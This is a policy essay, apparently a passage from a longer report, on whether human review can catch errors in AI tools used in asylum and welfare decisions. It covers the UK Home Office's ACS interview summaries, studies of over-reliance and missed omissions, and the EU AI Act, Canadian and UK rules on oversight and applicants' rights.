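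An official could ask the family for more documents. But she could not tell whether the score reflected a real problem with the application or the parent's nationality, so she could not set aside the discriminatory part. She also had little room to be lenient about small mistakes, because the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their share of the childcare costs. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many falling deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

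Human review therefore existed formally but failed badly, mainly because officials lacked the information to question the score and the rules made even a fair review dangerous for the family. Inattention was not the main cause. The algorithm was also only part of the problem, since fraud investigators treated all the clients of some childminding agencies as suspects, which they could have done without any software.

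A reviewer who sees only flagged files can also reproduce a system's bias while treating every file the same way. Suppose one in ten applications contains an error, among Dutch and non-Dutch parents alike. If the model flags 30% of non-Dutch parents' applications and 10% of Dutch parents', but selects at random within each group, an even-handed official will find errors for 3% of non-Dutch parents and 1% of Dutch parents. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that oversight in public services generally depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent reviewers does not ensure they see the right ones.

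ACS works differently because every claim goes to an official, but that official can face a similar lack of information. The Dutch official saw a score without reasons, and a caseworker who reads only a summary sees conclusions about an interview without the interview itself. The caseworker has an important advantage, though, because she can open the transcript.

### Reviewing what a language model wrote

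The newest experiments mostly involve language models and show large benefits alongside frequent mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors gave 736 answers, first unaided and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. But when the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer only 64.6% of the time.

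In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers to a question adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The questions that the model got wrong were also hard for people working alone, who answered 19.3% of them correctly. People who saw the model's suggestions answered 24.6% correctly, a difference that chance could explain, so the wrong suggestions did not clearly make anyone worse. Wrong suggestions may do more harm in asylum cases, because a caseworker who reads the whole interview transcript will often notice a fact that a summary could lead her to overlook.

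Asking the model more questions may not help much either. In the first study of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with nine of ChatGPT's 13 wrong answers, and follow-up questions did not make them more accurate. The sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

Medical notes are probably the closest parallel to ACS that researchers have studied in detail. Software records a consultation and summarises it, and a doctor has to check the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. It also describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors and omissions for physicians to find. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, and noticed omissions roughly as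 often as outright errors.

This is surprising, because an omission seems harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, cites simulation studies suggesting that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. The two findings are compatible if doctors know what a note on a given complaint should contain and notice when a standard item is missing. An asylum claim has fewer standard items. A caseworker would expect a summary to mention the applicant's religion, but she has no reason to expect it to mention that militiamen returned the day after his brother's arrest.

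Review can also work well. *For the record* reports that human review of notes made with speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition makes different mistakes from language models. A misheard word often produces nonsense, while a language model's false sentence usually reads naturally.

Summaries written by people are not a safe alternative. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The test was strict, since a good short note can leave facts out deliberately. A fair trial of ACS would compare its summaries with caseworkers' own notes, but the Home Office has not published such a comparison.

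### Does it matter which account an official reads first?

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether 278 people saw an AI summary of customer reviews before or after the reviews themselves. Participants imagined buying four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, then again after each source. The researchers rewrote some of the real summaries to make them negative, so that summary and reviews sometimes conflicted.

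Participants anchored on whatever they read first. AI summaries had more influence when read before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Only the reviews could displace an impression formed from the other source. Negative summaries influenced participants more than positive ones. When the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

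Choosing garbage bags is very different from judging a fear of torture. But if the pattern holds, a caseworker who starts with the summary can correct a good part of the first impression only by going on to read the whole transcript. The stronger effect of negative summaries would be a particular concern in asylum cases, where one sentence that casts doubt on the applicant could outweigh several that support him.

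Wang and colleagues also found that people often underestimated how much the AI summaries influenced them. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. This weakens one of the Home Office's main pieces of evidence. Its evaluation looked for over-reliance on ACS by interviewing eleven users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. Sincere users would be expected to give much the same answers whether or not the summaries had influenced them.

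### Do the saved minutes fit a full reading?

In the pilot, ACS cut the average time to review a transcript by 23 minutes, from about 72 to about 49. Illingworth argues that reviewers would otherwise have spent those minutes reading the transcript, so ACS saves time only to the extent that its summary replaces the transcript.

The Home Office answers that the summary replaces nothing, because decision-makers must still read all the evidence. Pilot users told the evaluators that ACS did not replace any stage of the process. On this account, the summary only helps officials read the transcript more quickly.

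Both accounts could be true of different officials. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, so in 49 minutes an official could read roughly 11,800 words, or about 47 pages if a page of transcript holds 250 words. An official with a 30-page transcript could read every word, study the summary and have time left over. With a transcript of 50 pages or more, she would have to read faster than usual or skip something, and would have no time to take notes or reread earlier answers.

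The Home Office has not published the average length of the transcripts in the pilot, so the 49 minutes do not prove that officials skipped anything. Officials may have saved time on rereading, making notes or working out what the claim was about. Some of the saving may not be real, because officials logged their own times and a few slow readers in the small comparison group could have shifted the average noticeably.

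One detail of the evaluation supports Illingworth. The users who saved little time because the summaries lacked references presumably searched the transcript for the passages, which would suggest that the people who saved the most time checked less. Even if everyone read every page, they may have read less carefully when going 32% faster with a summary in mind. The Home Office could investigate this by logging how long officials keep each transcript open and testing whether they remember an important answer that the summary left out.

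### How many faulty summaries get through?

The number of faulty summaries that go unnoticed is the number of cases multiplied by the share of summaries that are faulty and by the share of those that officials miss. Suppose officials use ACS in 1,000 cases and 22% of the summaries are faulty, as in the Home Office's sample. Of the 220 faulty summaries, 110 would go unnoticed if officials detected half of them, and 22 would if they detected 90%.

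Nobody knows the real detection rate. If caseworkers did only as well as the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, between 147 and 165 faulty summaries per 1,000 summaries would go undetected. The detection rate deserves more attention than it has received. Halving the share of faulty summaries from 22% to 11% while officials still detect half of them would leave 55 undetected, whereas raising detection to 90% without reducing the number of faulty summaries would leave 22. The error rate and the detection rate probably interact, because people may check less carefully as a tool makes fewer mistakes.

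An undetected fault does not always lead to a wrong decision. It may concern a minor date, or the official may grant asylum on other evidence. Some faults will favour the applicant.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows how much ordinary review can matter when a tool misses an error. It simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors. The main scenario assumes that the software flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64% of the detectable errors.

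When the simulation lowers the software's rate to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if reviewers look only at flagged cases, but 25 do if ordinary review continues alongside, because ordinary review finds errors in cases the software never flagged. These results depend on assumed rates and don't measure how well real reviewers perform. But the same reasoning applies to asylum, where reading the transcript is the ordinary review. If ACS gradually replaces that reading, the Home Office loses the check that would have caught the tool's omissions.

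### Changes that could help reviewers

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt claims in Los Angeles courts. The courts decide many of these claims without hearing from the debtor, after court staff check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, which has about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 for failing the requirements studied.

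The researchers built an assistant that extracts quotes and tables from the case file. A program checks that each one appears in the file, and a language model then recommends whether the case meets a requirement, with links to the evidence. The researchers had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and randomly gave some of the students the assistant.

The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students working alone. They did best on requirements that needed a long search through documents, making up to 62% fewer errors. On most requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, but accepted a few that students working alone would have judged correctly.

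This is probably the strongest evidence that human review of a language model can work in a legal setting. But the requirements were narrow, such as that the creditor give the date of the last payment. In an asylum interview, nobody can list all the important facts in advance. The students also had more than twice as long as court staff, and few cases were seriously defective.

In the experiment with doctors, those who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation, up from 34% without one. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, down from 92%. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Even so, a reference can make wrong advice look trustworthy to someone who doesn't open it. The Home Office would need to test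 whether caseworkers open the references, and a reference cannot point to an answer that the summary leaves out.

Highlighting the original may be safer than summarising it. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Newer models may write better summaries, but highlights keep the reader in the original, where she may still notice a passage that the software did not mark.

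Another option is to have the official form a view before she sees the AI's output. *First Impressions* gives some support for reading the source first, since a summary had less influence when it was read afterwards. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, participants who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer showed no comparable sign of over-reliance. But they gained little on the questions where the model was wrong, so the result is better evidence of independence than of accuracy. A caseworker could read the transcript, write down the main facts and her provisional view of the claim, and only then open the summary. That would remove much of the time the summary saves, so a department under pressure would presumably hesitate to adopt it.

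Prompts that only tell people to think harder are less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people judging AI-assisted writing. People given a prompt about assumptions were less accurate than those given no prompt, while a "what if" prompt did best. Few of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant.

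A second AI model could check the summary, but how well this works depends on the checker's design. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with a fact removed, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower. Most designs scored 50% to 63% on omissions, little better than chance, but 79% to 94% on added or altered facts. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even the better version of this design flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. It would be a useful addition to the very few checks ACS currently has, but a caseworker who treated an unflagged summary as complete would be worse off than without it.

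Managers could also seed errors by inserting known mistakes to see whether reviewers notice them. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. Biro and colleagues used seeded errors to measure what physicians miss. No experiment seems to have tested seeding as a safeguard for officials who use AI summaries. Seeding would give the Home Office the detection rate missing from the calculation above, but a supervisor would have to remove every seeded error before the official decided the claim. Training on old or invented cases would avoid the risk of a seeded error affecting a real decision, although officials who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

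### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green used the experimental findings to criticise the law. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, he argues, the policies help to legitimise flawed tools and let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". For example, a government can buy a poor tool, assign an official to check it and blame her for the mistakes she misses.

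His argument fits parts of the ACS rollout. When an MP asked about inaccurate summaries, Norris began his answer with the "human in the loop" principle, offering a rule about human review in place of a check on the summaries themselves. He also put the main burden of catching errors on caseworkers, who did not choose the tool and do not set their own workloads.

One could reply to Green that the evidence has changed, since the Los Angeles experiment shows that people can improve on a language model's recommendations when they have references, clear questions and enough time. Green could fairly answer that most official tools have not passed such a test, and that the Los Angeles court has not yet tried the assistant with its own staff.

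Baum and Laux offer a more conceptual reply, treating it as a design problem when one person has to both use a system and oversee it. On their account, a required signature is not enough for oversight, so much of what Green attacks would not count as oversight. This is a good reason to write stricter rules, but it does not quite answer Green, who complains that governments adopt the weak version and call it oversight. In separate work from 2023, Laux accepted that individual overseers are unreliable and argued for institutions that plan for this, for example by having groups make decisions and opening those decisions to outside scrutiny.

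Human review is worth keeping despite its failures, and Green does not propose dropping it. In the example above, a caseworker who catches half of the faulty summaries still protects 110 people. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it. For ACS, that would have meant giving caseworkers unscreened summaries of old cases before April 2026 and counting the faults they found. The pilot instead removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them.

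## What do laws and official rules on AI demand of human oversight?

None of the main official rules on AI expressly requires governments to show that reviewers catch a tool's mistakes before relying on those reviewers, as Green proposes. The EU's AI Act probably comes closest. It requires overseers who understand a system's limits and can overrule it, but these duties start only in December 2027, and a tool that summarises asylum interviews may be exempt. Canada's rules already apply to federal departments, though applicants have few ways to enforce them. The UK relies mostly on guidance.

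All these rules also apply only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision. For a summarisation tool like ACS, this threshold may matter more than the duties themselves.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, but an asylum authority in Germany or France that used a tool like ACS would have to comply with it. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the relevant uses in Annex III. Point 7 of the annex covers four uses in migration, asylum and border control:

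- lie detectors and similar tools
- systems that assess the risk a person poses, such as a security risk
- systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints
- systems that detect or identify people, apart from checks on travel documents

An authority cannot take a tool off this list by having a human make the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), listing depends only on a system's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that result from being listed. The draft's examples of high-risk uses include software that analyses speech to indicate where an applicant probably comes from, if officials use the result in judging the claim. DIAS, the BAMF's dialect software, closely fits this description.

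Article 14 requires providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, and to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case. The article explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

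Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a caseworker who knows about the bias can still miss an omission if she never opens the transcript. Article 14 does not expressly require her to read the transcript. The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, and EU or national law can waive even that requirement in asylum cases.

Baum and Laux point out that it also matters when an overseer can intervene. In the ACS pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before any caseworker saw them, which protected the applicants concerned. A specialist who finds a fault only after an applicant has been refused can improve the tool for later applicants, but someone else would have to reopen the case.

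The authority that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with too little time to read transcripts could reasonably say she lacks support, although the article does not mention workloads. The authority must also monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A failure rate of 22% in a sample of asylum summaries would at least raise the question of whether the authority must suspend the system.

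Two further duties in Article 26 would matter to applicants. The authority must tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists with the decision. The Home Office would breach this duty, because it does not tell applicants about ACS. The authority must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. German asylum cases spend more than a year in court on average, so an authority that kept logs only for the minimum period might delete them before a judge heard the case.

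Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the supervisory authority but need not publish the whole assessment. This requirement could force an asylum office to plan its human review in advance, though a well-written plan does not show that reviewers will find the system's mistakes.

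Article 86 entitles people to an explanation if they consider that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which an asylum refusal does. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the authority must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a tool like ACS, the explanation would have to mention that the official worked from a machine-written summary, but it would not necessarily include the summary itself.

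An authority may also struggle to explain or oversee a model that a company built. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found that developers who build on another company's model may lack the technical information to show that they comply with the Act. The organisation using the finished system may then find it hard to oversee. The study covered recruitment, but an asylum ministry that builds a tool on a commercial model would have the same problem. The ministry would usually be both provider and deployer, so it would be responsible for the finished system without being able to inspect the underlying model.

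### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

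| Duty | New systems | Systems in use before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Already applies | Already applies |
| Human oversight, deployer's duties and rights assessment (Articles 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 for public authorities, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice | Probably 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

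artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right under Article 86, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably fail.

The extra time for existing systems depends on when anyone in the EU first put that type of system into use, not on when a particular authority adopted it. If one ministry starts using a summarisation tool in November 2027 and another buys the same tool in 2029, neither has to comply until August 2030, provided the design stays the same. The BAMF has used DIAS since 2017, so it probably also has until then. Components of the EU's large migration databases that were in use before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry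 into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

A tool built on a language model may lose this extra time, because a significant change in its design triggers the duties immediately. Replacing the model could well count as such a change, since it can alter which facts the summaries include. Companies retire models so often that few of these tools are likely to keep the same model until 2030. But the regulation does not settle whether a new model counts, and an authority would have a strong incentive to argue that it does not.

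The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Article 4 had required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them only to take measures that support staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but until it applies, only the weaker Article 4 duty covers officials who work with these systems.

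Equality bodies and other organisations that protect fundamental rights can still get documents about AI systems. They must now request them through the supervisory authority, which can demand the documents from the provider or deployer.

### Would a tool like ACS be high-risk?

If an EU asylum authority introduced a copy of ACS in 2028, the tool would fall within point 7 because it would help officials examine asylum claims. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The exemption exists because such systems should not materially influence the outcome.

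The authority would argue that ACS only prepares for the official's assessment. It could rely on the European Commission's draft, which lists "neutral summaries for the file" among the exempt uses, alongside transcription and translation. The summaries must not suggest outcomes or next steps. ACS is not known to do either, and the Home Office requires its caseworkers to read all the evidence. If the EU authority has the same rule, ACS seems to fit the example well.

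An applicant's lawyer could use the same document to argue the opposite. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and treats a task as preparatory only if its possible effect on the assessment is very low. A tool that uses an applicant's statements to prioritise evidence remains high-risk. The draft exempts software that sorts a case file into folders, but only if it does not rank the documents by importance or leave any out.

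Every summary leaves something out. If a summary mentions the militia's visit to the Iraqi man's home but not that they asked for him by name, it in effect ranks the first fact above the second. The draft's passage on lie detectors describes harmless summaries as "neutral, non-prioritised", but it is hard to see how a short summary of a 50-page interview could avoid setting priorities.

Under the draft, a system loses the exemption if it introduces elements that are not in the applicant's statements. A lawyer could argue that a tool does this when it invents a death threat. The authority could answer that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and that hallucinations are not intended. This reply is weaker if the authority's own tests have shown that the tool regularly adds false statements. The draft does not make clear how often a tool could do this before it stopped being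 a neutral summariser.

A tool that described the man as inconsistent would lose the exemption, because the draft denies it to systems that assess credibility. The tool might also be profiling him, since the draft lists reliability among the personal aspects that profiling can evaluate. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task.

The authority would probably win on the draft's wording, because regulators are likely to start from the example that looks most like the tool. But the applicant's argument fits the purpose of the exemption better, because which facts a summary includes can change the result. The final guidelines could reduce this conflict by limiting the exemption to summaries that link each statement to the transcript and that the authority has tested for omissions.

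The answer for APS might be different. The draft treats a tool that only points officials to legal provisions and internal guidelines as preparatory, because it does not analyse the case. APS does something similar when an official asks it a general question about militias in Iraq. But if developers combined the two tools into one assistant that summarised the man's interview and matched his account to the country guidance, that assistant would probably be a high-risk system. The draft assesses linked tools together to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

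If the tool were exempt, Articles 14, 26, 27 and 86 would not apply to it, and the applicant would have no right under the Act to know about it. The provider decides whether a tool is exempt, so a ministry that built its own tool would make that decision itself. The ministry would have to document its reasons, which national authorities could ask to see, and register the tool in an EU database. The public cannot see the part of the database that covers asylum systems.

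The Commission's guidelines are not law, and only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

### Europe's treaty, Canada's directive and the UK's guidance

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities' use of AI and requires countries to provide effective procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects someone's human rights. The official explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard. It adds that reviewers should have the necessary competence,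 training and authority, which is close to the wording of Article 26 of the EU's AI Act.

An applicant could find the treaty's threshold easier to meet than the EU's. The treaty's rules on remedies cover decisions that AI made or "substantially informed", and people should get enough information to contest them. If an official based a refusal mainly on an ACS summary, it would fit "substantially informed" fairly well, whether or not the summary was neutral, but a refusal based on a full reading of the transcript might not.

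But the treaty leaves countries much freedom in how they carry it out. It can take effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, and it binds only those that ratify. The UK has signed it but has not made it part of domestic law, as Open Rights Group's barristers noted in March 2026, so an asylum seeker cannot rely on it directly in a British court. The treaty also creates no court of its own. Countries must instead set up national oversight and report to one another.

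Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, introduced it in 2019. It covers technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so its threshold for coverage is probably the lowest of the four. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publish the result and apply the safeguards for the system's impact level.

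The four levels run from little or no impact to very high impact with irreversible effects. At Levels I and II, software may make the decision without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points during the process and make the final decision. A tool that summarised refugee interviews should be rated Level III or IV, since a wrong refusal can do irreversible harm.

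The level depends on a points score, though, and strong safeguards can lower that score. A score above 50% of the maximum puts a system at Level III, but a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation gets a 15% deduction. A system that scores 55% could therefore drop to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but it is odd to let them remove this requirement.

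The requirement would change little for a tool like ACS, because a human already makes the final decision. The directive's rules on testing, outside review and explaining decisions would probably help applicants more. The directive binds departments as internal government policy, so the main penalties for ignoring it are administrative. An applicant might cite a breach when challenging a refusal in court, but the directive itself gives no right to compensation or a new decision.

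The UK has the least demanding rules. The Government Digital Service's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for departments, including "You have meaningful human control at the right stage". Under the Playbook, humans should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Departments are supposed to follow it, but Parliament did not enact it, and the barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole is binding.

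The barristers still consider the Playbook useful, because it lets campaigners judge the government by its own standards. They compared ACS and APS with it and concluded that the Home Office was not following it in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was not. They criticised the department for never measuring how often APS is wrong, and for publishing too little about what counted as accurate in the ACS pilot. The scoring criteria that emerged in September 2026 partly address the complaint about ACS. The complaint about APS seems just as strong as before, since the Home Office has stopped testing the tool.

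The UK also has a public register of government algorithms, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly. This duty comes from government policy, not legislation, and has exemptions for matters such as national security. A full record describes the tool, the model and the arrangements for human oversight. Open Rights Group needed a six-month investigation to identify the model behind ACS, information the register is meant to make easy to find.

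A department could argue that a summary does not significantly influence a decision, and an EU authority could similarly argue that a summary is only preparatory. Even a complete record describes a tool only in general terms, so the Iraqi man could not learn from it whether anyone had used ACS on his interview. The duty to notify people of solely automated decisions would not help him either if a caseworker played a meaningful part in the decision.

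| Rules | Who must review | With what powers | What the applicant learns | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Competent, trained staff | To disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | That the authority uses the system, plus an explanation on request | National supervisory authorities |
| Framework Convention | A human, as one possible safeguard | To review the decision before or after it is made | Enough to contest the decision, where appropriate | National bodies, with reports to other member countries |
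| Canadian directive | A human decision-maker at Levels III and IV | To make the final decision | How and why the department reached the decision | Departments and the Treasury Board |
| UK Playbook and register | A human, for high-risk decisions | To exercise meaningful control | What the public register contains | Mainly the departments themselves |

The EU's rules have the strongest enforcement because an outside authority can investigate. For asylum systems, that authority will usually be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. But each EU country decides how far it can fine public authorities, so a ministry that breaks the rules may face only an order to comply.

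### Why compliance does not settle Article 3

An authority could follow all these rules and still breach the ban on inhuman treatment. Suppose an EU asylum office assesses its summarisation tool, trains its staff, tells the Iraqi man about the tool and keeps all the logs. But the official misses the passage in which militiamen asked for him by name, and the authorities return him to a place where he faces a real risk of torture. The office may have complied with the AI Act, but under *F.G. v. Sweden* the state still had to assess the information he gave it.

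The AI Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is acceptable. That is a sensible way to regulate a product used in many cases, because no tool is perfect. But Article 3 protects each person facing removal, so an authority cannot justify removing someone to a real risk of torture by showing that its software is usually accurate.

The Commission's draft explains that classifying a system as high-risk under the AI Act does not make its use lawful under other rules, and that asylum authorities must still respect non-refoulement. The same must be true of an exemption from that classification. If ACS counts as preparatory, its provider avoids some duties under the Act, but the official still has the same duty to examine the claim.

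An authority can also break the rules on AI without breaching Article 3. An asylum office might forget to tell the man about a high-risk tool, but its official might still read the whole transcript, understand the danger and grant him asylum. The supervisory authority could order the office to give proper notice in future, but the man would have no complaint about how the office examined his claim.

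## Can the person affected discover and correct an error?

An asylum seeker in the UK has a reasonable chance of correcting a wrong refusal if he reaches a judge, but almost no chance of learning that an AI summary contributed to it. The Home Office lets him correct the record of his interview, but does not show him the summary that ACS makes from it or tell him that one exists. Illingworth rightly stresses this contrast, but goes too far in calling the summary the document the official "actually reads", since nobody outside the Home Office knows how many officials skip the transcript.

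### Why the Home Office does not tell applicants

In August 2026 the minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. The department had already given its reason in a freedom of information response, which Open Rights Group's barristers quote. It said ACS is an additional aid and "does not replace or negate the requirement" that the decision-maker review the full transcript.

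Officials have always made notes, and nobody expects the Home Office to send an applicant his caseworker's highlighted copy of the transcript. The Home Office's reason holds if every official reads the whole transcript, because a bad summary then does little harm. It fails when an official has skipped the transcript, which is when the applicant's own check would matter most. A caseworker also knows roughly what she left out of her own notes, but not what ACS left out of its summary.

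A lawyer would not find ACS in the government's public register of algorithms either. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has one entry, for a tool that handles visitor visas. The department says that development of the asylum tools began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Other public bodies, including the schools inspectorate and the courts service, have already registered their own summarising tools, so registration can't be prohibitively difficult. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has released its data protection assessments of the asylum tools only in redacted form.

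### Is there a right to see the summary?

Open Rights Group's barristers argue that the common law duty of fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. They think the Home Office's current failure to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful. Their argument rests on how much an applicant stands to lose, and they think it is strongest for ACS, because applicants know better than anyone what they said in their interviews.

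No court is known to have decided this point, but judges have previously ordered public bodies to disclose their working. One case the barristers cite is *Eisai v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). The institute, which advises the health service on whether drugs are worth paying for, had used an economic model to assess treatments for Alzheimer's disease. It gave the manufacturer a read-only copy, so the company could not change the assumptions and run the model again. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy.

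The Iraqi man from the earlier examples has much more at stake than a drug company, and checking a one-page summary is far easier than testing an economic model. But the model in *Eisai* was central to the institute's advice, while the Home Office would say the summary is only a reading aid. A judge who accepted this might decide that a fair refusal letter and access to the transcript were enough. The barristers would have a stronger case if they could show that officials often decide from the summary, but the Home Office has refused to disclose how officials use it.

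Data protection law may offer an easier route, because it doesn't depend on how much the official relied on the summary. A summary of an applicant's interview is his personal data, so he can normally ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. Article 16 of the UK's data protection regulation also lets him have incomplete data completed, which could help when a summary omits something important. The Home Office can refuse such requests if granting them would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control, but the barristers cannot foresee how letting an applicant read a summary of his own interview would do that.

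A lawyer could therefore ask for the ACS summary in every claim, without waiting for the Home Office to say it has made one. But the department normally has a month to answer, and an applicant in the UK has only 14 days to appeal against a refusal. The applicant could appeal first and use the summary later, if the Home Office has kept it. An applicant without a lawyer is unlikely to know that there may be a summary to ask for.

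It would be better to show the Iraqi man the summary before the official decides. An interpreter could read its 300 words to him in a few minutes, and he would probably notice that the second militia visit was missing. His corrections would also give the Home Office information it lacks about the tool, since caseworkers reported only seven bad summaries in four months.

This also carries a risk, because a tired or frightened applicant might approve a bad summary, and an official might later hold his approval against him. The Home Office could reduce the risk by inviting corrections without asking for a signature, and by treating the transcript as the only record of what he said. Applicants could do less to check APS answers, because few of them know the country reports, but their lawyers could check them.

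### What European law lets people check

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, requires authorities to make an audio recording of the asylum interview as well as a written report or transcript. The applicant can comment on mistranslations, misunderstandings and factual mistakes in the report or transcript before the authority decides. The authority must inform him of the document's full content, with an interpreter if he needs one, and will normally ask him to confirm that it is accurate. There are exceptions, mainly where a court can use the recording as evidence in an appeal.

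These rules would cover a tool that wrote the official interview report. If a language model left the second militia visit out of that report, the applicant would have a chance to add it. But the rules do not clearly cover a tool like ACS, which summarises a transcript that the applicant may already have approved. An asylum office could follow the rules on interview records and still give its officials a summary that the applicant has never seen. Lawyers can generally inspect the information on which the office based its decision, and the applicant's lawyer could argue that this includes the summary. The office would presumably reply that it based the decision on the transcript. The EU's AI Act will require notice of high-risk systems from December 2027, but a summarisation tool may be exempt.

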